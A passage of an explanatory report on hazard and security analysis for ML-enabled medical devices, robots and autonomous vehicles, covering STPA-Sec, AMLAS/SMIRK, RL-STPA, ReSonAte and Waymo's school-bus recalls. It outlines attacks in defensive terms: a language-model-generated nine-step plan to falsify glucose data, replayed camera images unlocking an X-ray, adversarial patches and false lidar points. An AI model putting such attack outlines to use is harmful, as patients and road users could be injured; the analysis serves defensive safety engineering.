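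As in the security-informed HAZOP, adding attackers does not change the upper part of the analysis, so a premature X-ray stays on the list when somebody publishes a new attack. Leveson (2020) also argues in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* that security work should go beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out. A design based on that view would prevent an intruder from starting an X-ray even after they got into the hospital network.

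*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* points out that STPA-Sec is less suited to security problems that do not affect safety. For example, MammoBot's thermal images could leak without anyone giving an unsafe command. A team can add loss of privacy to its list of losses, but it will probably find leaks more easily by tracing where the data goes than by examining commands.

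The team also needs to know which attacks are feasible, which a hospital engineer may not know. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) built tools that search public records for weaknesses in a medical device and the equipment connected to it. The researchers focus on false data, which an attacker can feed to a learned component without touching the component itself.

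One example is d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses. The hazard is hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, and the unsafe control action is to inject too much insulin. The tools identified a known flaw in a type of Wi-Fi router that a patient might have at home. A language model then received a description of the system and the flaw and produced a nine-step attack. In outline, the attacker breaks into the patient's network through the router, intercepts the glucose readings on their way to the cloud server, and replaces them with false ones. Although the app, the glucose meter and the insulin pump all work correctly, the learned component then predicts the wrong blood sugar level and the app recommends too large a dose.

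Nobody carried out this attack, so the nine steps are only a hypothesis for the manufacturer to test. The tool also doesn't account for any protection the device already has, and the analyst has to discard attacks that would fail. But the general danger is real, and Mitra and colleagues found that more than 64,000 insulin pumps were recalled because a stranger nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and change the settings.

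In earlier work, the group examined 15 medical devices with learned components and, based on published weaknesses rather than attacks on the devices, judged 11 of them susceptible to false data. One of the 15 is MammoScreen, which looks for signs of breast cancer in mammograms. False data could reach it through the server that stores the images. Mitra and colleagues also read the summaries that manufacturers had submitted to the American regulator. For more than 65% of devices with learned components, the summary described either no security assessment method or an inadequate one. Some of those manufacturers may have done more security assessment than they published.

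### The X-ray command again, with an attacker

In this invented example, an attacker has got into the computer that processes MammoBot's thermal images and wants to cause UCA28, the premature X-ray. But under R24, the X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed.

The attacker records a few seconds of images of the patient sitting still and plays them back in a loop. The software compares each image with the last, finds almost no movement and reports a stable posture. Meanwhile, the patient is slipping sideways. The arms are still and the patient agreed a moment ago, so two more conditions hold. The radiographer sees on the display that the posture is reported as stable, and confirms.

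The four conditions in R24 are not fully independent, because the radiographer's confirmation partly depends on the same images as the posture check. The attacker satisfies both conditions by falsifying this one source of data. A camera that froze by accident would have the same effect, so this scenario belongs in the safety analysis too.

The designers could add a time stamp and a digital signature to each image at the camera, which would reveal replayed images as long as the attacker did not have the camera's key. They could also compare the images with readings from the force sensors in the robot's wrists, since a patient who slips will change the load on the arms. This comparison would also detect a frozen camera, but it helps against an attacker only if the force readings reach the lock without passing through the compromised computer. The assurance case would then need another goal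 at level 5, that false posture data cannot unlock the X-ray, supported by a test in which engineers replay old images while a mannequin moves.

An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the clinic would have a much easier job, because falsifying any one of the four conditions keeps the X-ray locked. Every condition the designers add gives the attacker another way to do this. The patient would receive no radiation, but she would also miss her mammogram.

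## Pedestrian detection and other learned components

An engineer carrying out an FMEA on a camera can start from known faults, such as a cracked lens or a loose wire. A trained pedestrian detector has no such list of faults. Even a small detector may have more than seven million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can miss a man in a dark coat even though every parameter has the value that training gave it and the processor has done its arithmetic correctly, so the FMEA has no failed part to start from.

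The analyst can still list the detector's possible errors. It may miss a person, report one who isn't there, or put a real person in the wrong place. But nobody can say in advance which images will cause these errors, or how often such images will turn up on a given road. ISO 21448, a separate car industry standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Developers who follow it reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and test the system to find unknown ones.

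### From a decision to a data set

Two guides from the University of York explain how to do this. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system, and *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers its learned components.

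A team following SACE first describes where the system will work, what it will do unaided and which scenarios it will meet. The team then finds the points in each scenario where the system has to choose between actions. At each point, it compares what is really there with what the software has detected, and works out where each choice leads. One of the guide's examples is a driverless car arriving at a roundabout:

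| Cyclist on the roundabout | Software detects a cyclist | Car's action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Enters | Possible collision with the cyclist |
| Yes | No | Enters | Possible collision with the cyclist |
| No | Yes | Stops | Possible rear-end collision |
| No | No | Enters | Safe |

The first two rows describe the same hazardous scenario: the car enters the roundabout while a cyclist is on it. SACE leaves the detection error out of the hazard description because it is only one possible cause. The team can therefore list hazards without knowing how the detector will fail. They must still think to include the cyclist, so the guide requires a separate check that the list of scenarios is complete.

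The team then writes safety requirements for the whole vehicle, such as keeping enough distance to react if the car in front brakes suddenly. The team may also define a reduced operating domain for use after a fault. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue only at low speed.

Engineers then divide the requirements among the subsystems and look for new hazards at each level of the design. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using HAZOP for the early levels, with guide words adapted to perception. "Less" means the software detects fewer objects than there are, "part of" means it detects only part of an object, and "other than" means it puts an object in the wrong class. They also propose two new guide words, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". FMEA and fault trees become useful once the engineers have chosen actual components and know their weaknesses,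 such as a camera that works badly in low, bright sun.

AMLAS applies when a requirement is assigned to a learned component. Each of its six stages produces part of the safety argument, and together they require 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) worked through all six stages in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They published the code, the data and the complete safety case, which companies almost never do.

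| AMLAS stage | Task | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decide which safety requirements fall on the learned component | Don't miss pedestrians; don't brake for other things |
| 2. Requirements | Make them measurable | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect suitable data | Simulated pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it internally | Training on three types of adult |
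| 5. Verification | Test on data that had no influence on training | 208,884 images, tested by engineers who had not developed the model |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component inside the whole system | 38 driving scenarios, and a randomly varied copy of each |

### Rating SMIRK's two hazards

SMIRK's requirements came from a HARA workshop. Under ISO 26262, a HARA rates each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that kill or may kill the victim). Exposure is how often the relevant driving situation occurs, from E0 ("incredible") to E4 ("high probability"), as worded in an example from the documentation tool Sphinx-Needs. Controllability runs from C0, where almost any driver could avoid the harm, to C3, where hardly any could.

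The standard has a table that turns the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Adding the three numbers gives the same result, provided none of them is zero. A total of 10 gives level D (the strictest), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower requires only ordinary quality management.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the severity is very high, but so is controllability, because the driver can still brake. If it brakes for no reason, which they call ghost braking, the severity is somewhat lower, but the driver has no chance to counteract it. If the exposure is E3 in both cases, a missed pedestrian might rate S3, E3 and C1, a total of 7 and level A. Ghost braking might rate S2, E3 and C3, a total of 8, which puts it at the stricter level B even though it is less severe.

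That order depends on having a driver. In a driverless car nobody is ready to brake, so missing a pedestrian is rated C3, and its total rises to 9 and its level to C. A team that reused SMIRK's safety case for a driverless car would have to redo the ratings before looking at the test results.

Chia et al., in *Infrastructure-Based Pedestrian Risk Tagging Methodology to Support AV Risk Assessment*, point out that the ratings mainly reflect the electronics inside the vehicle and depend less on conditions outside it, which makes them less relevant to perception. A rating also does not explain how a hazard comes about, so Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, link the hazards in a HARA to the losses in an STPA and model the car's evasive manoeuvre as a set of states with rules for moving between them.

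### The detector and the check for unfamiliar inputs

When SMIRK's radar picks up an object ahead, the software divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the detector, a standard model called YOLOv5 that the researchers trained to draw a box around any pedestrian. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, a car four seconds from a stationary pedestrian is 78 metres away, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements.

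A second learned component, an autoencoder, then checks whether the object resembles anything in the training data. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a small fraction of its size and then rebuilds it. Because this one learned only from the training images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar things badly. If the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images contain. Finally, simple rules catch absurd results, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.

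The researchers needed the check because the detector alone produced too many false positives. Their simulator contains spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders as well as people, and the detector sometimes took a cone or a pyramid for a pedestrian. The results on the verification images show what the check gained and what it cost:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and check |
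|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component easily met two further requirements. Its largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and it took at most 52 milliseconds per image, against a limit of 100.

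Within 80 metres, the check cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The trade is reasonable if a driver can deal with a miss, as the HARA assumed. Some of the false positives would not have caused ghost braking. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true one is at least half of the area they cover together, so a loose box around a distant child counts as a false positive even though braking would be the right response.

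### What the test numbers leave open

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the requirement in the last row of the table has two versions. The specification allows 1% of five-image sequences to have more than one miss, while the results apply a limit of 3%. The detector with its check has a rate of 2.3%, so it meets only the looser limit.

The extra misses are also very unevenly distributed. The verification images show three types of pedestrian, none of which appeared in the training data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 misses the check added, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. The way the researchers generated the data suggests that each type appears about equally often at that range. If so, the complete component missed roughly 8% of the close images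 of the worker, compared with 3.2% overall.

Borg and colleagues examined children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found that the results met the limits. They did not do the same for the worker, although one of their robustness requirements is that the component identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The check probably worked as designed, since the worker was unlike the people in the training data, but the car must still treat an unfamiliar pedestrian as a pedestrian.

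Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide argument templates for systems with learned components. Under these templates, a result like this would appear in the assurance case as a defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim. The templates distinguish reasons to believe a claim is false from reasons to think its support is weak. The figures for the construction worker are of the first kind because they count directly against the claim about appearance. The use of simulated images is of the second kind because it leaves little reason to think SMIRK would succeed on a real road, though it doesn't show that SMIRK would fail.

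The system tests were more encouraging. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity, including in all four with the construction worker, and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two scenarios, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead while the car was travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit her. In the other, the car braked from 11 metres per second to about 3 before impact. SMIRK never braked for a shape in the 13 scenarios that tested for ghost braking.

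These results hold for a very easy operational design domain. SMIRK is designed for a country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The simulator contains only what people add to it, so the model learned to tell people from cylinders but was never shown a dog, a signpost or a shadow. Borg and colleagues list this lack of variety among their main lessons and say that how to specify such negative examples is still an open question. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, which may have affected the system tests.

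SMIRK is now of historical interest. According to Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry, *SMIRK*, the code had gone more than two years without a change, and RISE Research Institutes of Sweden warns in *SMIRK*, the page that hosts the code, that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Its main influence has been as a worked example. In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) followed AMLAS and SMIRK to write a safety case for a small self-driving car at a four-way junction. She also had the language model GPT-4 write safety cases, which were close in meaning to published ones but only moderately accurate.

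### Altered signs, patches and false lidar points

An attacker can interfere with a learned component without touching it, by changing what its sensors pick up. Stickers on a speed limit sign may make a classifier read a different number. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, computed to mislead a particular kind of model, that someone can wear or attach to a surface. A carefully timed laser can make a lidar register points where there is no object.

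Like forged commands, these tricks add causes to a hazard analysis but rarely add hazards. A team can therefore enter them in the same worksheet as accidental errors, using the guide words from SACE:

| Deliberate input | Guide word | Error | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered speed limit sign | Other than | The software reads a higher limit | The car drives too fast past a school |
| Patch on a coat | Less | The software misses the wearer | The car does not brake |
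| False lidar points | More | The software detects an object that isn't there | The car brakes hard in front of a lorry |

"Erroneous but credible" fits all three rows. A TARA of the same car would then rate how easy each trick is to carry out.

A claim about adversarial patches needs different evidence, however. A miss rate of 3.2% is an average over ordinary images. An attacker searches for a patch that defeats the detector, and may find one however low that average is. Taking more images doesn't help much either, because a patch on somebody's coat stays there from one image to the next, while an unlucky shadow may disappear. Testers would have to design patches against the detector, print them, and see whether they still work as the car approaches, since distance, angle and light all change what the camera records.

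SMIRK's argument would not hold under such an attack, because it contains no claim about attacks. SOTIF excludes them, so Borg and colleagues set security aside. It is harder to say how well the design would support such a claim if someone added one.

SMIRK brakes only if the radar, the detector, the check for unfamiliar inputs and the simple rules all agree, so ghost braking is difficult to cause. False radar points alone would only make the system examine the camera image, which would show an empty road. An attacker would need something that passes every stage, perhaps a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on a radar-reflecting board. The check for unfamiliar inputs might well accept it, because the photograph would look like the training data.

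Preventing SMIRK from braking is much easier, because the attacker has to defeat only one of the four. A patch that fools the detector would be enough, as would a pattern that the detector recognises as a person but the autoencoder rebuilds badly. Since SMIRK never reconsiders a rejected object, one such image could prevent braking for the whole encounter. The construction worker nearly did this by accident. A designer who expected attacks might have the car slow gently for anything unfamiliar in its path, and accept some needless braking.

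### STPA for behaviour learned by trial and error

AMLAS is for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes. Some robots learn by reinforcement instead. The software tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each one. It gradually arrives at a policy, a rule for choosing an action in any situation, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible. Rewards further in the future count for less. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

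*E*[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ],

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a number slightly below 1.

Such a policy is awkward for STPA, which examines commands one by one. A trained policy may go straight from sensor readings to motor settings, with no separate "avoid the tree" command anywhere inside it. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, change most of the steps to deal with this:

| Step | Ordinary STPA | RL-STPA |
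|---|---|---|
| Purpose | List losses and hazards | The same |
| Control structure | Draw controllers, commands and feedback | Divide the mission into phases and test each separately |
| Unsafe control actions | Examine each command | Examine what the policy does in each phase |
| Loss scenarios | Reason about causes from the diagram | Run experiments with noise, delays, faults and bad weather |
| Requirements | Constrain the design | Limit where the system may operate, or change its training and start again |

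The division into phases is the most useful idea here. The developers train the policy on the whole mission, so that it can learn behaviour that spans several phases, but they test it one phase at a time. They can also score each phase with its own formula. For obstacle avoidance, the drone loses points in proportion to how far it intrudes on the minimum distance:

penalty = −5 × (*d*ₘᵢₙ − *d*) / *d*ₘᵢₙ.

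With a minimum of 25 centimetres, passing a tree at 15 centimetres costs 2 points.

The test system was a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest, modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadcopter. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained it for 20 million time steps and divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They report results for the obstacle avoidance phase, in which the drone has to get past a tree in different winds.

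| Wind (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees instead of one and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The researchers attribute most of the failures to one unsafe action, in which the drone steers too weakly around the obstacle. They conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training.

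That conclusion is too generous. The baseline consisted of 20 flights, and the other percentages are also consistent with 20 flights each. If so, 95% means that one flight in 20 failed, and a true failure rate of one in five could give the same result. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of one in ten. The drone also flew within 25 centimetres of the tree in calm air, and the researchers list flying that close as a hazard.

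The experiments show when the drone fails more clearly than why. "Does not steer strongly enough" describes the failure without explaining it, and the link with wind is a correlation. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the causes inside the network remain unclear and that testing can miss rare cases. They added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for a later paper, so there is no evidence yet that using the analysis to guide training makes the drone safer. It is also unclear how much STPA contributed, because an ordinary test in rising wind would have produced the same table. STPA does add a record of which hazard each failure belongs to, which an assurance case needs.

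### ReSonAte: updating the risk during operation

A wind limit of 4.5 metres per second is useful only if the drone can determine the wind speed. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) goes further by recalculating the risk continuously while a vehicle is moving. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, whose centre represents the moment when control of a hazard is lost. The left side shows the threats that could lead to that moment and the barriers that may stop them. The right side shows the possible consequences and the further barriers that may still prevent them.

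The main example is a simulated car in a city. The two threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. The barrier against both is the learned driving software, which should slow the car in time. If it doesn't, the car approaches an obstacle too fast, which is the central event. The last barrier is a radar-based emergency brake. If that also fails, the consequence is a collision.

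An ordinary bow-tie is a static drawing. Hartsell and colleagues give each threat a frequency and each barrier a probability of success, both of which depend on *s*, the current state of the car and its surroundings. The rate of the middle event is the sum over all the threats, each reduced by the barriers in front of it:

*R*(middle | *s*) = Σ *R*(threat | *s*) × Π [1 − *P*(barrier succeeds | *s*)].

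The rate of the consequence follows in the same way:

*R*(collision | *s*) = *R*(middle | *s*) × Π [1 − *P*(barrier succeeds | *s*)],

where the barriers are now the ones on the right.

As an invented example, suppose the car meets a crossing pedestrian 0.5 times a minute and another vehicle once a minute. The learned software handles 90% of these encounters, and the emergency brake handles 80% of the rest. The middle event then occurs 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 times a minute, and a collision 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 times a minute. If mud covers a camera and the software's success rate falls to 60%, the collision rate rises to 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12 a minute. The car could respond by slowing down or stopping.

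The probabilities come from simulation. To measure one barrier, the researchers generate scenes that contain only one threat and count how often the barrier fails. If it fails *k* times in *n* scenes, they estimate its chance of success as

1 − (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

so four failures in 48 scenes would give 0.9. The added 1 and 2 stop a short run of successes from producing a perfect score. They used 300 simulations for the barrier against other vehicles, and measured how blur, blocked cameras and unfamiliar images each affected it. On the road, monitors look for the same problems. One of them is an autoencoder much like SMIRK's, but its output raises the estimated risk and doesn't cancel anything.

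Multiplying the barrier probabilities together assumes that the barriers fail independently once the state is known. This assumption is less risky here than in a plain fault tree. Heavy rain may impair both the cameras and the radar, but if rain is part of the state, the calculation already treats both barriers as less effective. The assumption can still fail if the state omits a cause that affects more than one barrier.

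The researchers tested ReSonAte in 608 simulated drives with varying weather and camera faults. Drives with higher estimated collision rates had more collisions, although estimates above one collision a minute were too high. The researchers also compared ReSonAte with a fixed estimate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average across the drives. This gave the fixed estimate an advantage, because nobody could have known the average beforehand. ReSonAte still fitted the results better, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of one, so the evidence for ReSonAte is far stronger than a likelihood ratio of 30.9 would indicate.

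They also tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. When one thruster lost power, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its other thrusters. These changes are plausible, but they come from a single run, and the researchers had not yet compared the estimates with actual collisions.

A car that crashes nearly once a minute provides plenty of test data. Collisions involving a car fit for public roads would come from rare combinations of circumstances that random simulation seldom produces. Hartsell and colleagues suggest steering the simulations towards such cases, but did not try it.

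ReSonAte is one answer to the complaint, made about the quarry, that a static assurance case goes out of date. The argument can include a goal that the remaining risk stays below a threshold. If the estimated risk rises above the threshold, the goal no longer holds and the vehicle moves to a safe state. This works only for dangers that the monitors can detect. If a patch hid a pedestrian without triggering any monitor, the estimated risk would stay low even as the car drove towards the pedestrian.

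Running the monitors also lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on a powerful desktop computer, although calculating the risk took only 0.3 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 2.7 metres in the extra 0.193 seconds. If the driving software has to wait for the monitors, the team must add that distance to the car's stopping distance and check that the car still meets the braking requirement.

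## Robotaxis in service: Waymo's safety case and the UN rules

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. A fleet that drives this much soon encounters rare situations. Waymo has also published much of the method behind its safety case, so outsiders can compare it with what happened on the road.

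*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gave the first account of Waymo's safety work, when the company had driven only 74,000 miles without a human driver. It sorted that work into three layers: hardware, driving behaviour and operations. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) turned the layers into three classes of hazard, based on the source of the harm.

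| Class of hazard | Source of the harm | Waymo's example |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural | The design of the vehicle and its equipment | A blind spot caused by where the sensors sit |
| Behavioural | The way the car drives, whether or not anyone intended it | Driving too close to other road users |
| In-service operational | The service around the car | Badly secured cargo, or a malicious person getting into the car |

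A hazard in one class can have a countermeasure in another. A team could deal with a blind spot by adding a sensor, or by making the car slow down wherever it cannot see. The classes also overlap, and Favarò and colleagues keep them mainly to help divide the work between teams.

For each hazard, Waymo's analysts trace a chain of events from a trigger, through something hazardous the car does, to harm. The triggers include broken parts, software limits, misuse and deliberate attacks. Attacks are therefore further causes of hazards already on the list, as they were in the security-informed HAZOP.

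The top claim of the safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". To support it, Waymo needs acceptance criteria for each class of hazard, and it has published a scheme for choosing them only for driving behaviour. The scheme has five attributes:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one that somebody else started
- whether the behaviour concerns obeying the law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
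- whether the car is working normally or has a fault
- whether the criterion applies to single events or only to totals

If no criterion covers a combination, such as a car breaking a traffic law without malfunctioning, the gap is visible. This is a useful check on the criteria, but it depends on the hazard list. Favarò and colleagues state that their approach assumes a "sufficiently exhaustive" list of hazards, and every argument from hazards needs the same claim of completeness.

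### Twelve criteria for a software release

Waymo repeats its review whenever it wants to put a new version of the system on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the review's twelve criteria. The last column shows the layers each one covers: architecture (A), behaviour (B) and operations (O).

| Criterion | What the reviewers examine | Layers |
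|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazard analyses, and the requirements that came out of them | A, B, O |
| 2. Cybersecurity | Vulnerabilities, rated by ease of attack and by impact | A |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test | A, B, O |
| 4. Collision avoidance | Test conflicts started by others, compared with a reference model such as an attentive human driver | B |
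| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers | B |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | B |
| 7. Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of compliance in traffic | B |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | B |
| 9. High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | B |
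| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result | A, B |
| 11. Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time | A, B, O |
| 12. Field safety | Problems found in service, with the option of suspending it | A, B, O |

Hazard analysis is the core of criterion 1. The analysts list the causes of each hazard, including malfunctions, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. They then estimate how likely each cause is and how severe the outcome could be without mitigation. Any cause whose risk exceeds a set target needs a countermeasure. The work is complete when the analysts have finished every planned analysis and engineers have implemented and verified the resulting requirements. Reviewers also judge how broad and deep the analyses were. The choice of technique depends on the hazard and the setting.

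Criterion 2 works much like a TARA, and the analysts may also consider who would want to carry out an attack. Its restriction to the architectural layer is odd, because the 2023 paper gives a malicious person getting into the car as an example of an operational hazard and warns that operational practices can create security weaknesses. Criterion 1 may cover some of these cases as misuse, but it is unclear which team would consider, for instance, someone deceiving the staff who answer questions from the cars.

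The specialist in charge of each method reports on the new release, a steering committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether to approve it. The board can approve a release with limits, such as fewer miles, fewer cities, no dense fog or a gradual rollout across the fleet. No criterion has formal priority, and the board combines them by judgement, although Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked releases.

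Some judgement is unavoidable, because blind spots and traffic offences can't sensibly be added together. But this means a release could miss one target and still go ahead without anyone outside the company knowing.

### What outsiders cannot check

The 2025 paper leaves out the numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Neither paper includes Waymo's list of hazards, the results for any particular release or the safety case itself. The 2023 paper describes itself as "a methods paper, not a results paper". Waymo has published separate studies of its crash rates and of how it sets some targets, which help with criteria 4 and 5 but much less with the rest.

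At Waymo, the team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who carry out the analyses, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should reduce the confirmation bias that Hawkins described, but all of these people work for the company that wants to launch the service.

SMIRK's published safety case was detailed enough for an outsider to notice the system's trouble with the construction worker. An outsider can't find such problems in a robotaxi from a list of criteria, so for now the main outside test of Waymo's safety case is how its cars behave.

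### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross the road. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* recounts that in September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one. The car passed near children on one side of the bus, then passed the stop arm on the other. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

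The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 such cases and asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children were travelling to and from school, according to an NHTSA email asking the company whether it had complied.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall, which for a robotaxi means a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, reported that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. It applied to software from the 20 August release up to but not including the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Waymo told NHTSA that the whole fleet had the new software by 17 November.

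But the cars continued to pass stopped school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January, and the NTSB later added one from 25 March to its investigation (Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, but it did not disclose the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

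Waymo disputes the impression these figures give. In January its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). Waymo also says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026)). That is mildly encouraging, but a car gets a citation only if somebody records the offence and pursues it.

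Comparing the cars with human drivers requires knowing how often the cars meet a stopped bus. If Austin's 19 cases came from 2,000 encounters, the cars failed about 1% of the time, and if they came from 20,000, about 0.1%. Waymo's criterion 7 allows for a success rate per encounter, so the company may well have the figure, and publishing it would settle much of the argument.

### A known hazard with poor controls

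Waymo almost certainly foresaw that a car might pass a stopped school bus. The rule against it is in every American driver's handbook, and criterion 7 begins with thoroughly identifying the traffic laws that apply. The hazard is also easy to classify by the five attributes, because the harm could be very severe, the car starts the conflict, the behaviour concerns obeying the law, and nothing in the car has broken.

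NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) supports this. It describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then set off again before its lights went out or its stop arm folded away. The software had evidently detected the need to stop. The engineers seem to have missed a "proceed" command given too early as a cause, although checking for commands given too early is a standard part of STPA. Since the recall starts with a particular release, an update in August probably introduced the fault or made it worse. The review of that release did not prevent the fault from reaching the road.

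According to the same report, Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles. If that feature made the cars start moving, a measure that helped with criterion 6 (impeded progress) caused a failure under criterion 7 (rules of the road). The cars could pass separate tests of the two behaviours, and the conflict would appear only in a test that combined a stopped bus with a reason to move.

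The incident on 12 January had a different cause. The car stopped for the bus, but other vehicles drove past it. The car then prompted a remote assistant, an employee who advises the cars without driving them, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. In STPA's terms, a person gave the controller false feedback, and the controller issued a command that would have been right if the feedback had been true.

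The same hazard therefore arises in two of Waymo's layers. The August fault was in the car's behaviour, while the January error came from the service around it, so even a perfect fix for the first would not have removed the second. A safety case would need a separate goal for each. The second goal could rest on a rule that an assistant's "no" is never enough on its own to release a car that has stopped for a possible school bus. Some cars would then wait longer than necessary behind parked buses, which seems a minor drawback.

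Waymo could also use a cruder control and limit where and when its cars drove. It did this for two other faults in 2026. When software allowed cars to drive into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA. When cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving (NHTSA). The Austin school district had asked for a similar limit by time of day, but in January a Waymo car was still on the road while a bus was picking up children.

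In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman concluded early in 2026 that the recall had not fully solved the problem, and expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Nobody outside the investigations yet knows what caused most of the later incidents, and some may have causes quite unlike these two.

Peña may be right that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, who often pass school buses illegally, but a good average does not support the specific claim that the cars stop for school buses and stay stopped. Criterion 5 counts near collisions and simulated collisions as well as real ones, but it could still miss a car that passes a stopped bus when nobody is close to its path.

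### A traffic cone on the bonnet

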